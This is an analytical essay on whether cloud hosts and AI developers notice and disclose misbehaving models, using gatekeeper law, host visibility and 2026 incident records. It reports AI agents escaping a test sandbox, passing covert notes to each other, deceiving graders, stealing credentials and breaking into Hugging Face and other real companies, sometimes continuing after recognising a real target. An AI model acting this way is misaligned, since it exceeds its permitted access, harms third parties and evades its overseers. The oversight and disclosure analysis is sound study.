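The idea of using a host as a gatekeeper comes from older work on fraud. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish private parties, such as the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent companies, for failing to stop someone else's wrongdoing.

Slides by Boatright (2007) list some of Kraakman's conditions for imposing such a duty on gatekeepers. Direct penalties on the wrongdoer must be ineffective, market incentives must be too weak to make gatekeepers intervene on their own, and the law must be able to make them intervene. Kraakman's later survey adds that much depends on how easily a wrongdoer can find a less scrupulous gatekeeper. Anthropic uses several hosts, so one host's refusal to run Claude would not remove it from the others' machines.

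Kraakman's original question is also limited to parties who are "not the primary authors or beneficiaries of misconduct". An accountant who approves false accounts earns a fee, but most of the proceeds go to the client, so a moderate penalty can outweigh what the accountant gains. A penalty large enough to make a disinterested gatekeeper act could be too small to make an investor act. Under the formula, if the chance of exposure is 10%, a host with no shares will act once *k* exceeds $10 billion, while a host with a 14.7% stake will act only once *k* exceeds $54 billion.

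The comparison between fraud and AI is imperfect, because a model's misbehavior may not benefit anyone. If Claude broke into a hospital's computers, Amazon would gain nothing from that, but it would gain from keeping Claude on sale, and therefore from staying silent. The condition still applies, but to the benefits of concealment rather than the proceeds of a crime.

Ordinary gatekeepers also have conflicts of interest. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, counts financial dependence on clients among the well-known weaknesses of gatekeeping. Defenders reply that an auditor's signature is worth money only while people trust it. Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, objects that a rational gatekeeper will weigh the long-term loss of trust against the short-term gain from a false assurance, and may choose the gain. Hosts' main business isn't selling assurances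 about AI models, so they may have less of this kind of reputation to lose.

Hosts may be better able than auditors to resist pressure from customers. A client can punish a strict auditor by hiring another. *The New Gatekeepers*, a 2020 law review article, contrasts such auditors with large companies that regulators have ordered to police their business partners, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with Google and Amazon. A small supplier may not survive losing a customer of that size. A host falls somewhere between an auditor and one of these large companies. Its customer, the developer, can threaten to leave, but moving may take a long time when advanced chips are scarce.

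### The case for owners

Owning a business arguably makes a company better at monitoring it. Kraakman's survey gives several reasons for holding a company liable for its employees' misconduct. The company may understand the risks better than they do, monitor and discipline them better than a court could, and find the person responsible when an outsider would struggle. Partnoy cites a related argument by the legal scholar Howell Jackson that financial holding companies can act as gatekeepers for the businesses they own.

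A compute provider that invests in a developer may receive technical information that a provider without a stake would not, and the developer might listen to the investor sooner.

An investor's better access could matter more than its higher threshold for acting, since a host cannot report a fault it never notices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investor would notice 60% of serious faults and act on 50% of those, while a disinterested host would notice 20% and act on 90%. The investor would deal with 30% of all serious faults and the disinterested host with 18%, so a conflict of interest does not by itself make an owner the worse defender.

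Size may also help. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable*, another law review article, cites many studies suggesting that large companies are easier to govern than small ones, because their misconduct is more visible and they have more to lose when it comes out. DuPont is a counterexample. It was large, respected and careful of its reputation, and Shapira and Zingales chose it because conventional theory would have rated it among the least likely offenders. One case chosen for that reason shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they do.

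The comparison with employers also has limits. An employer can give orders and dismiss people, whereas Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic. An employer can be legally liable for what its staff do at work, but shareholders are not ordinarily liable for a company's debts. The argument about owners is therefore strongest for Google and Gemini, where one company has the access, the control and the liability. It is weaker for a minority investor, which has an owner's financial interest but only some of an owner's powers.

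A stake gives an owner more to protect only if the owner still holds it when the truth comes out. Spindler (2019), in *Optimal Deterrence When Shareholders Desire Fraud*, argues that a company's current shareholders can have an incentive to misreport, because those who sell before the bad news pass the loss to the buyers. If a 14.7% owner expected to sell half its shares in time, its threshold would rise from 20% to 30%. Amazon and Google could hardly sell that much in time, so this matters less for them.

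### When the host sells a rival model

If Claude disappeared from the market, some of its customers might switch to Amazon's Nova models. If the host gains *g* from such customers, acting now costs it *sA + h − g*, so its threshold falls to (*sA + h − g*) / (*sB + k*). This formula leaves out any similar gain after a later exposure, when customers might be angry with the host as well.

For the 14.7% owner in the small-contract example, a gain of $5 billion lowers the threshold to 8%, the same as for a host with no shares and no rival model, so the two conflicts of interest cancel out. Once the gain passes $8.35 billion, the threshold falls below zero, and the host makes money by raising the alarm even if the fault would never have come out. It may then be tempted to exaggerate a minor fault or report one that doesn't exist.

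A host without shares reaches that point at a much smaller gain, just $1 billion. Owning part of the developer therefore makes a host less likely to act on a false alarm, because it bears some of the loss it causes. A large hosting contract has a similar effect. Jing puts SpaceX's agreement to supply Anthropic at $45 billion, which gives SpaceX a strong reason not to drive Anthropic out of business, even though the two are rivals.

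A rival host would also be well placed to make an accusation sound plausible. Jing points out that a compute provider can learn when a customer trains its models, how heavily it uses the machines and what its research priorities are. She worries that SpaceX could pass this information to its own AI business, but a host could also use it to add convincing detail to a misleading report that outsiders lack the data to check. A false report could still bring a lawsuit against the host, and other developers might hesitate to rent from a company that had treated a customer this way.

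Rules that make honest reporting easier can make malicious reporting easier too. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines laws that reduce a company's liability if it reports wrongdoing. Tuch discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, modelled on money-laundering rules, that would require gatekeepers to report mere suspicions to a regulator and give them immunity in return. A host that would prefer not to look too closely could no longer excuse its silence by saying it wasn't sure, but a host with a rival model to sell would gain legal protection for reporting a competitor on thin evidence. The proposal protects only gatekeepers who act in good faith, which a regulator would find hard to judge when the host profits from the report.

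## Can a host see that a model is misbehaving?

A host's incentives only matter once it suspects that a model is misbehaving. Whether it does depends partly on how much of the model's work passes through its systems in readable form. A company that rents out machines can read far less of that work than one that runs the model itself.

### What the owner of a leased cluster can see

A host that leases out a cluster can see little more than who pays the bill, how hard the equipment is working and when. Heim and colleagues argue that this is enough to recognise the type of work and measure the computing used.

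A host can infer the type of work from the pattern of activity. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one problem for weeks and constantly exchange results. Serving a finished model to users produces many small, separate jobs, whose number rises and falls with demand. To estimate the amount of computing, the host multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reach, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, do about 10²⁵ calculations.

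A host can use such figures to check a developer's declarations, but they are much less useful for judging how a model behaves. According to Heim and colleagues, a host cannot check finer details without access to the customer's code and data, such as whether the customer ran a particular evaluation (a test of a model's abilities). A model that solves a programming exercise honestly may use the same chips for the same time, at the same cost, as one that breaks into a stranger's server to steal the solution.

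A host can learn a little more from network traffic. A machine that suddenly contacts thousands of unfamiliar servers looks suspicious whatever software it runs. But encryption hides the contents of most traffic, and AI developers have legitimate reasons to download huge amounts of web data. If a developer uses several hosts, each host also sees only part of the evidence, which is one reason Heim and colleagues want all providers to report in a standard form.

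### How confidential computing narrows the view

Ordinary encryption protects data while it sits on a disk or travels through a cable. A chip has to decrypt the data to work on it, and at that moment the machine's owner could in principle read it. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor decrypt the data only inside a protected area that the host's administrators cannot inspect.

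Before the customer sends anything secret, it asks for proof of what software is running in that area. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer sends its data only if the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches that of the software it expected.

The host can still see the bill, the running time and the volume of traffic, but it can no longer inspect the workload in an emergency, even if a victim complains or a court orders it to. This is a difficult problem for safety policy because the same barrier stops a dishonest employee of the host from stealing the model's weights.

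Heim and colleagues also think the technology could help oversight. With more research, it might let a customer prove details of its work, such as what data it trained on, without showing the data to the host. The customer would have to cooperate, and someone would have to know in advance which details were worth proving.

### What a managed model service can see

On a managed model service, customers' prompts and the model's answers pass through the cloud company's own software. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, so their doubts about whether a provider can see the details of a customer's work don't apply here.

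Microsoft offers OpenAI's models in this way through Azure. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* summarises a March 2025 post in which Microsoft said that these services run on its own servers with no live connection to the models' developers. This reassures customers who don't want the developer to read their prompts, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring its own model. The conflict of interest is most serious where the host can see the most of what a model does. If an OpenAI model did something unauthorised while a bank was using it through Azure, the only companies with the evidence might be the bank and Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

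The evidence available to a host depends on its terms of service, which determine how long it keeps prompts and answers, whether its staff may read them, and whether a customer can opt out. Software that checks each request and then discards it can block an obviously harmful one, but it leaves no record for later reconstructing what an agent did over several days. A filter for harmful requests may also miss a misbehaving model, since the model can misbehave when the customer's request is innocent.

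Microsoft also scans prominent models for malware, backdoors and tampering. These scans can find malicious code in a model's files but are unlikely to reveal what the model will do when it gets stuck on a difficult task.

Even a complete transcript can mislead a reader who lacks context. If a model issues a command to delete a database, the host sees the command but may not know whether the customer authorised it. A similar problem arose when Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data, investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies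 the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face finished the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### When a company runs its own model

Google faces no such barriers with Gemini. It can examine the model's weights, its answers, the commands it issues and its chain of thought, which is the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. But someone still has to review this material, and there is an enormous amount of it.

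Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task on their own, and the model seriously misbehaves in ten of them. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other sessions raises about 1,009 alarms a day, of which about 1,000 are false. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the company needs about 63 people working eight-hour days, and they will spend more than 99% of their time on false alarms.

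OpenAI had this kind of access to its own agents in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Who noticed what in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents escaped their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find solutions to the exercises.

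The table combines dates from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, Hugging Face's disclosure, and Hugging Face's later timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The information on the May probing comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
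|---|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI's agents used two Hugging Face accounts to probe the site | Nobody on record; an outside researcher found the traces in September |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's security tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service | OpenAI's staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the service |
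| 9 July, 02:28 | The first agent action that Hugging Face later recovered | Nobody on record |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody on record |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recovered action | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion at about this time |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | It did not know whose model was responsible |
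| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents were again active inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's security tool raised an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials | OpenAI recognised that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | |

Accounts differ on when the agents entered Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) gives 9 July. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf gives 11 July, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, and OpenAI's report gives the same date. The later date is more likely, because the agents spent the two days before it preparing on other companies' services.

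Hugging Face found the intruders with its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security data. It shut them out, reported the break-in to law enforcement and published its account within about three days. The agents had moved through its systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the warning took longer to reach staff that weekend.

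OpenAI took much longer to understand what had happened. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later a security tool detected new misconduct by agents inside OpenAI, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singles out this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

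OpenAI therefore did not recognize its role until nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face, and a week after they had stopped. Luck also played a part, because the alert on 19 July concerned a new attack on OpenAI itself. If the agents had done nothing more after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

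### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in. Around 26 May, more than six weeks earlier, an internal team noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test. The people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed harmless.

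The failure of 4 July was harder to dismiss, because staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders responsible for incident response treated the episode as a flaw in one piece of software. According to OpenAI, they did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other or why this mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another route to the internet.

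OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Each account has also added to the known history. In August, Fortune traced the first signs to 7 May, based on what OpenAI staff had told a security conference. OpenAI's full report then dated the first file that agents left on the internal service to 20 April. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that Hugging Face had been probed on 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Researchers who examined his evidence told Reuters that the activity went beyond what OpenAI had described, though they saw no sign that the May attempt had succeeded.

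In another incident, OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' malicious activity on RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, discovered it, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Automated monitors check the agents' chain of thought and commands for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI had used such monitoring before, but mainly on its staff's coding assistants and much less on research. The claim is plausible, because OpenAI found that the models' reasoning was very explicit about attempts to deceive the software that graded them, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for. A host that leased machines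 to OpenAI could not run such a monitor without access to OpenAI's data.

### Whether any compute provider noticed

There is no public record of any compute provider, including Microsoft, noticing the agents' misconduct. Hugging Face credits its own monitoring with the discovery, while OpenAI credits its own tools and staff. A host might have warned OpenAI privately, so the lack of a public record doesn't prove that no host noticed.

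It is unclear which company hosted the affected systems. According to Willison's account of OpenAI's conference talk, the agents collected credentials from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing passwords and keys, so Microsoft probably ran at least one service they accessed. A machine identifier in OpenAI's report has the format Amazon Web Services uses, so another part of the environment may have been Amazon's. Neither clue establishes who owned the chips that ran the models.

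Some of the misconduct passed through a cloud company's systems. On 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud service that OpenAI used. The provider probably had a record of the requests. But the agents used OpenAI's own credentials, and to the provider they would have looked much like engineers doing maintenance. To recognise a break-in, the provider would have needed to know what OpenAI's engineers were supposed to be doing that day.

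Modal, a cloud company that rents computing power to software developers, saw a different part of the incident more clearly. One of its customers had left an application open to the public, and from 9 July the agents used it as a base for their attack on Hugging Face. According to Forlini, Modal confirmed that an OpenAI agent had gained access but said its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Hugging Face amended its account to clarify that nobody had hacked Modal itself.

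Modal's statement is about its barriers between customers, which apparently held. It doesn't address whether anyone at Modal noticed that strangers had been using a customer's machine for several days. The machine contained evidence of their activity. While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

Modal had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI's model, so if it failed to notice the agents, a commercial stake is a poor explanation. Identity checks would not have helped, because the agents never opened an account and instead took over a genuine customer's application.

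### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, 2026). In July, Hugging Face risked little more than losing a customer if it embarrassed OpenAI. Nvidia has much more at stake in the success of frontier developers because it both supplies and invests in them.

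The purchase gives Hugging Face no reason to tolerate intruders, and Nvidia can afford better security. The risk is greater for outsiders who depend on Hugging Face's openness. Wiedermann-Moeller presumably found the May probing in publicly accessible traces. If Hugging Face deleted old files sooner or restricted access to its records, it could make such research impossible without suppressing any reports, and it could justify the change on grounds of privacy or cost. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has asked for anything like this.

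### Motive, visibility or attention

OpenAI's main failure was inattention. It had access to everything its agents wrote and did, and its staff saw parts of the problem on three occasions without putting them together. Deliberate concealment is unlikely, because a company that knew it was responsible would have had little reason to ask Hugging Face on 17 July whether its data was safe. A commercial motive may still have influenced the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, since stopping it would have delayed the research.

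Limited visibility better explains the hosts' behaviour. They may have had records of what the agents did, but they lacked the information to tell which actions were unauthorised. The incident is therefore very weak evidence about whether a host would protect a model in which it had a stake, because no host is known to have faced that choice.

Long before any incident, however, a host's motives can affect what it sees. The host negotiates its access to a customer's work, decides how long to keep records, and sets the budget for people to check alarms. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. A host that applied the same rule to its largest customer would lose money every time it paused work on suspicion alone. It could avoid most of those losses by making the alarm less sensitive, and outsiders would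 find it hard to tell that decision from ordinary engineering.

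## Would it tell anyone?

Google both develops and hosts Gemini. In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into three companies' computer systems during a security test. Google confirmed this publicly on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

### The Gemini break-ins

Irregular, an Israeli company that frontier developers hire to test their models before release, ran the test. It was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular had given the fictional target the same name as a real company and left internet access on by mistake.

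Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* relays the Journal's account of three runs. In one, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. In the other two, it searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them to get in. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company.

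Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Google told the news agency AFP that it learned of them that month and then investigated, according to Sözcü's *Laboratuvarda korku dolu anlar*. Nothing public suggests that anyone at Google had noticed them earlier. Google therefore took two to three months to find out, probably because of poor monitoring, and then chose to wait about seven weeks before telling the public.

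Google says it privately informed all three companies and the federal authorities, though it has not said when, or which agencies. Those warnings went to the people who most needed them, since the companies could change their passwords and withdraw the exposed login details. Google did not tell its customers, other developers or independent researchers.

Google argued that it did not need to disclose the incidents publicly because the model had caused no harm and had stopped. It did not regard them as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses in its systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately".

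The comparison with a bug bounty is weak because a company that runs one has invited people to attack it, and none of these three had. Jack Cable, head of the security company Corridor, told the Journal that Google was focusing on the incidents' severity when the real problem was that its agent had attacked the wrong company. He thought Google was hiding behind rules written for reporting software flaws, according to CzechCrunch's *Omyl kvůli stejnému jménu*.

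Google's claim that the model stopped is more substantial and may well be true. But Google has named neither the model nor the victims, so outsiders cannot verify the claim. If it is true, it would also help other researchers learn which models hold back when a test turns out to be real, and Google had no obvious safety reason to keep that information private.

Google's silence is hard to explain as a calculated attempt to protect Gemini's sales. Irregular, three victims and federal officials already knew, so Google must have expected a good chance of exposure. But it may have expected exposure to do little financial harm. Alphabet's shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading when the news came out, according to Asianet Newsable. One evening's trading is a crude measure, but it gives no sign that investors punished the delay. When a company would lose almost no money by disclosing an incident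 or by being found out, it has little financial reason to hide the incident or to announce it, and an ordinary dislike of bad publicity may be enough to keep it quiet.

### How quickly other developers told the public

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and those companies' models attacked real organisations too. The table also includes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

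| Event | When the company knew | Victims or authorities told | Public told | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini entered three companies in May | End of July, from Irregular | All three companies and federal authorities, on unstated dates | 18 September | Questions from the Wall Street Journal |
| Claude models entered three organisations, starting in April | 24 July, from Anthropic's own review | Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July but could reach only two | 30 July | The review, which followed OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face |
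| An OpenAI model exploited a real website during an Irregular test | 29 July, from Irregular | Affected parties, on an unstated date | 4 August | Notices from Irregular and AISI |
| An OpenAI model exceeded the limits of an AISI test that began on 25 July | 3 August, from AISI | AISI notified the people and platforms affected | 4 August | AISI's notice |
| A Meta model entered one company during an Irregular test | Late July, from Irregular | Affected parties, on an unstated date | 5 August | Not stated; Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed theirs |

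Once they knew, Anthropic took six days to tell the public, OpenAI took six days in one case and one day in the other, and Meta took about a week. Google took roughly eight times as long as Anthropic.

Anthropic was no quicker than Google to notice. Its earliest incident dates from April, about three months before it found out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that turned up six with unauthorised access. Runs this rare are hard to spot by chance, but Anthropic found them within two days of starting to look. It had the transcripts all along and began searching only after OpenAI's announcement.

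The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Those incidents might have stayed secret if Anthropic had said nothing, so its disclosure is better evidence of candour than an admission forced by a reporter. The post also included embarrassing details. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and it continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

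Anthropic also had something to gain from disclosing its incident. OpenAI had admitted to a worse one nine days earlier, and Anthropic's post lists how its own case differed. Anthropic called the episode closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Disclosure was easier still for later companies. By the time Meta spoke, readers had already seen two similar announcements, and Meta could point to the same supplier. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said that its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

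Meta is the most useful comparison with Google because it also builds its own models and owns large data centres. If combining the two roles were enough to keep a company quiet, Meta should have been as slow as Google. Google sells cloud computing to outside businesses, which might make it more sensitive about break-ins, but two companies are too few to establish that.

### The tester that waited for its customers

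Irregular knew about all four companies. In mid-August it published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a report on its investigation, saying it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly until a month later. Perhaps Irregular did not count Google as relevant, or believed that Google had finished its own process. Either way, a reader in August would have wrongly concluded that every affected developer had come forward.

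The report gave no total of incidents. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether any had occurred beyond those OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

Irregular may have had legitimate reasons for discretion. A tester that announced its customers' failures without permission would soon lose customers, and developers would lose a useful check on their models. But Irregular's position resembles that of a host with a large contract. It had no reported stake in Google, and it warned the developer promptly but left the public announcement to the developer.

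AISI sells nothing to the companies whose models it tests. According to OpenAI (2026), it detected the unauthorised activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. AISI published its account about a week later, which was no faster than Anthropic or OpenAI, but it gave more detail. The Record noted that AISI named the models, counted the incidents, gave the times of detection and committed to an independent review. Speed alone is therefore a poor test of candour, because a company can publish quickly and still leave out what an outsider would need to check its account.

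### How Microsoft and Google have handled their own security failures

Cloud companies have faced similar choices for years over flaws in their own products. Three well-documented cases involve two of the largest hosts.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, Microsoft had not noticed the hackers. The State Department detected them using detailed access records that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan.

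The department alerted Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft told the public on 11 July. It was much slower to correct its explanation. In September 2023 it published a post saying that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when software fails. Microsoft then found no evidence that the file had contained the key, and told the Board in November that the post was inaccurate. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

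Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the Board had identified. Microsoft also gave more customers access to the detailed records. Still, the episode shows that a company can report a breach fairly quickly but leave a mistaken explanation of its cause uncorrected for months. With AI, the cause may be the most important part of the report. In a single incident, it can be true both that the test was badly configured and that the model kept attacking after identifying the target as real, but only the second gives customers a reason to worry about the model.

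*Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security and Left U.S. Government Vulnerable to Russian Hack, Whistleblower Says*, Renee Dudley's June 2024 investigation for ProPublica, described a flaw that Microsoft knew about for years. Andrew Harris, then a Microsoft employee, found in 2016 that an attacker already inside a customer's network could forge credentials for the customer's cloud accounts. He pressed colleagues to fix the problem and warn customers. By his account, one product leader replied that acknowledging the flaw could harm Microsoft's chances of winning government cloud business.

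Outside researchers published the technique in 2017, and Russian hackers later used it in the SolarWinds attack on American government agencies, which became public in December 2020. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. That view had a technical basis, because an attacker first needed deep access to the victim's network. The claim about Microsoft's motive rests largely on Harris's memory of conversations. If he is right, the threat of losing one large contract influenced a decision at a company that could easily have afforded the loss.

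The closest parallel to Google's silence about Gemini is its handling of a flaw in Google+, its social network. The flaw could have given outside apps access to private profile information from up to 500,000 accounts. Google found and fixed it in March 2018 but didn't tell the public until October, on the day the Wall Street Journal reported the story. The Journal had seen an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators' attention and invite comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal.

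Google replied that it had considered whether it could identify the users to inform, whether anyone had misused the data, and whether users could do anything in response. It had found no evidence of misuse. But the flaw had existed since 2015 and Google kept the relevant records for only two weeks, so most evidence of any misuse would have disappeared. Google presented the short retention period as a way of protecting privacy, but it also left the company unable to tell users whether the flaw had affected them.

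A few months later, Google found a second flaw in Google+, which affected 52.5 million users, and this time announced it within about a month. In 2024, more than five years after Google kept quiet about the first flaw, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over it. The settlement is about 0.01% of Alphabet's current market value.

### The case for waiting until a flaw is fixed

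There is a good argument for keeping some faults secret for a while, since attackers may exploit a published fault before it is fixed. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a repair. Google follows this practice in its own bug bounty. It says in *Expanding Transparency* that, for reports submitted from December 2026, it will automatically publish those that earn $10,000 or more once at least 30 days have passed since the fix.

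That rule does not cover AI incidents, but it indicates what Google considers a reasonable wait. Irregular says it had resolved its problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. Thirty days after that announcement was 29 August, almost three weeks before Google spoke publicly. The victims may have needed longer to secure their systems, but Google could have protected them by leaving out their names, as it eventually did and as Anthropic had done in July while still trying to reach its third victim.

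Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, shows how to disclose that a problem exists before disclosing the details. It normally gives the maker 90 days to produce a fix. Since 2025, it has also publicly named the affected product and the date of its report within about a week of reporting a flaw, and published the technical description later.

Applied to AI, this would let a company promptly disclose that its model had entered a stranger's system while withholding the method. Waiting for a complete repair makes less sense when the fault is in the model's behaviour. A software maker can write and test a patch, but an AI developer may not know how to stop a model from producing justifications for ignoring a warning. If customers knew about the problem, they could take precautions in the meantime, such as cutting the model off from the internet. A jailbreak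 is a harder case, because a description of it may be all an attacker needs.

### What the law requires, and of whom

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | Deadline | Who must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
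| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Frontier developer | New York State |
| EU code of practice, published in 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Model provider that has signed the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU code gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

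None of the three rules places a duty on a company merely for hosting a model. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, so Google must report a qualifying incident with Gemini but not one with Claude, even if Claude runs on Google's machines and Google owns part of Anthropic. In the EU, a "provider" is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, so a cloud company that only runs someone else's model is not a provider.

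Other laws do require hosts to report failures, but those of their own services. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on network security, cloud companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident affecting their services. If a model attacks a third party while the cloud works normally, the host could argue that its own service has had no incident. California's emergency office also accepts reports from the public, so a host could voluntarily report a customer's model.

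The definitions also exclude many incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers catastrophic harm, stolen model weights that lead to injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. On Google's account, the Gemini break-ins involved none of these. New York's amended law largely follows California's approach, so its shorter deadline would probably not have helped. The EU code's five-day limit seems more likely to apply, but a brief intrusion with no reported damage might not count as serious.

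Even a broader definition would not have guaranteed that the public found out. All three rules send reports to officials, and California exempts those reports from its public records law. Google says it told the federal authorities about Gemini. Confidential reports do not help a customer decide whether to trust a model this month, but they can still be useful. Companies may admit more to a regulator than to a newspaper, and the regulator can compare reports from several developers.

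### The incidents nobody has disclosed

The record contains only incidents that somebody eventually revealed. Suppose companies discover 20 incidents and announce 10 of them within a week, reporters reveal two more, and the other eight never become public. An outsider who sees only those 12 incidents would calculate that companies promptly announce 83% of them, when the true figure is 50%.

The Irregular cases partly avoid this problem, because one tester told several developers about the same fault at about the same time. Of the four known to have been warned, three told the public within roughly a week and the fourth waited until a newspaper asked. These cases are a better sample than a collection of scandals, but the sample may be incomplete. Irregular's August report did not indicate that Google was involved, and it could also have left out another developer.

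The four cases are also not independent. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that they are largely one problem at one supplier. That may go too far, because Anthropic says its three incidents arose in three different test scenarios. But the shared supplier made secrecy risky, because each company knew that Irregular had the evidence and that its rivals had received similar warnings. A fault known only to one company's own engineers would be much easier to hide.

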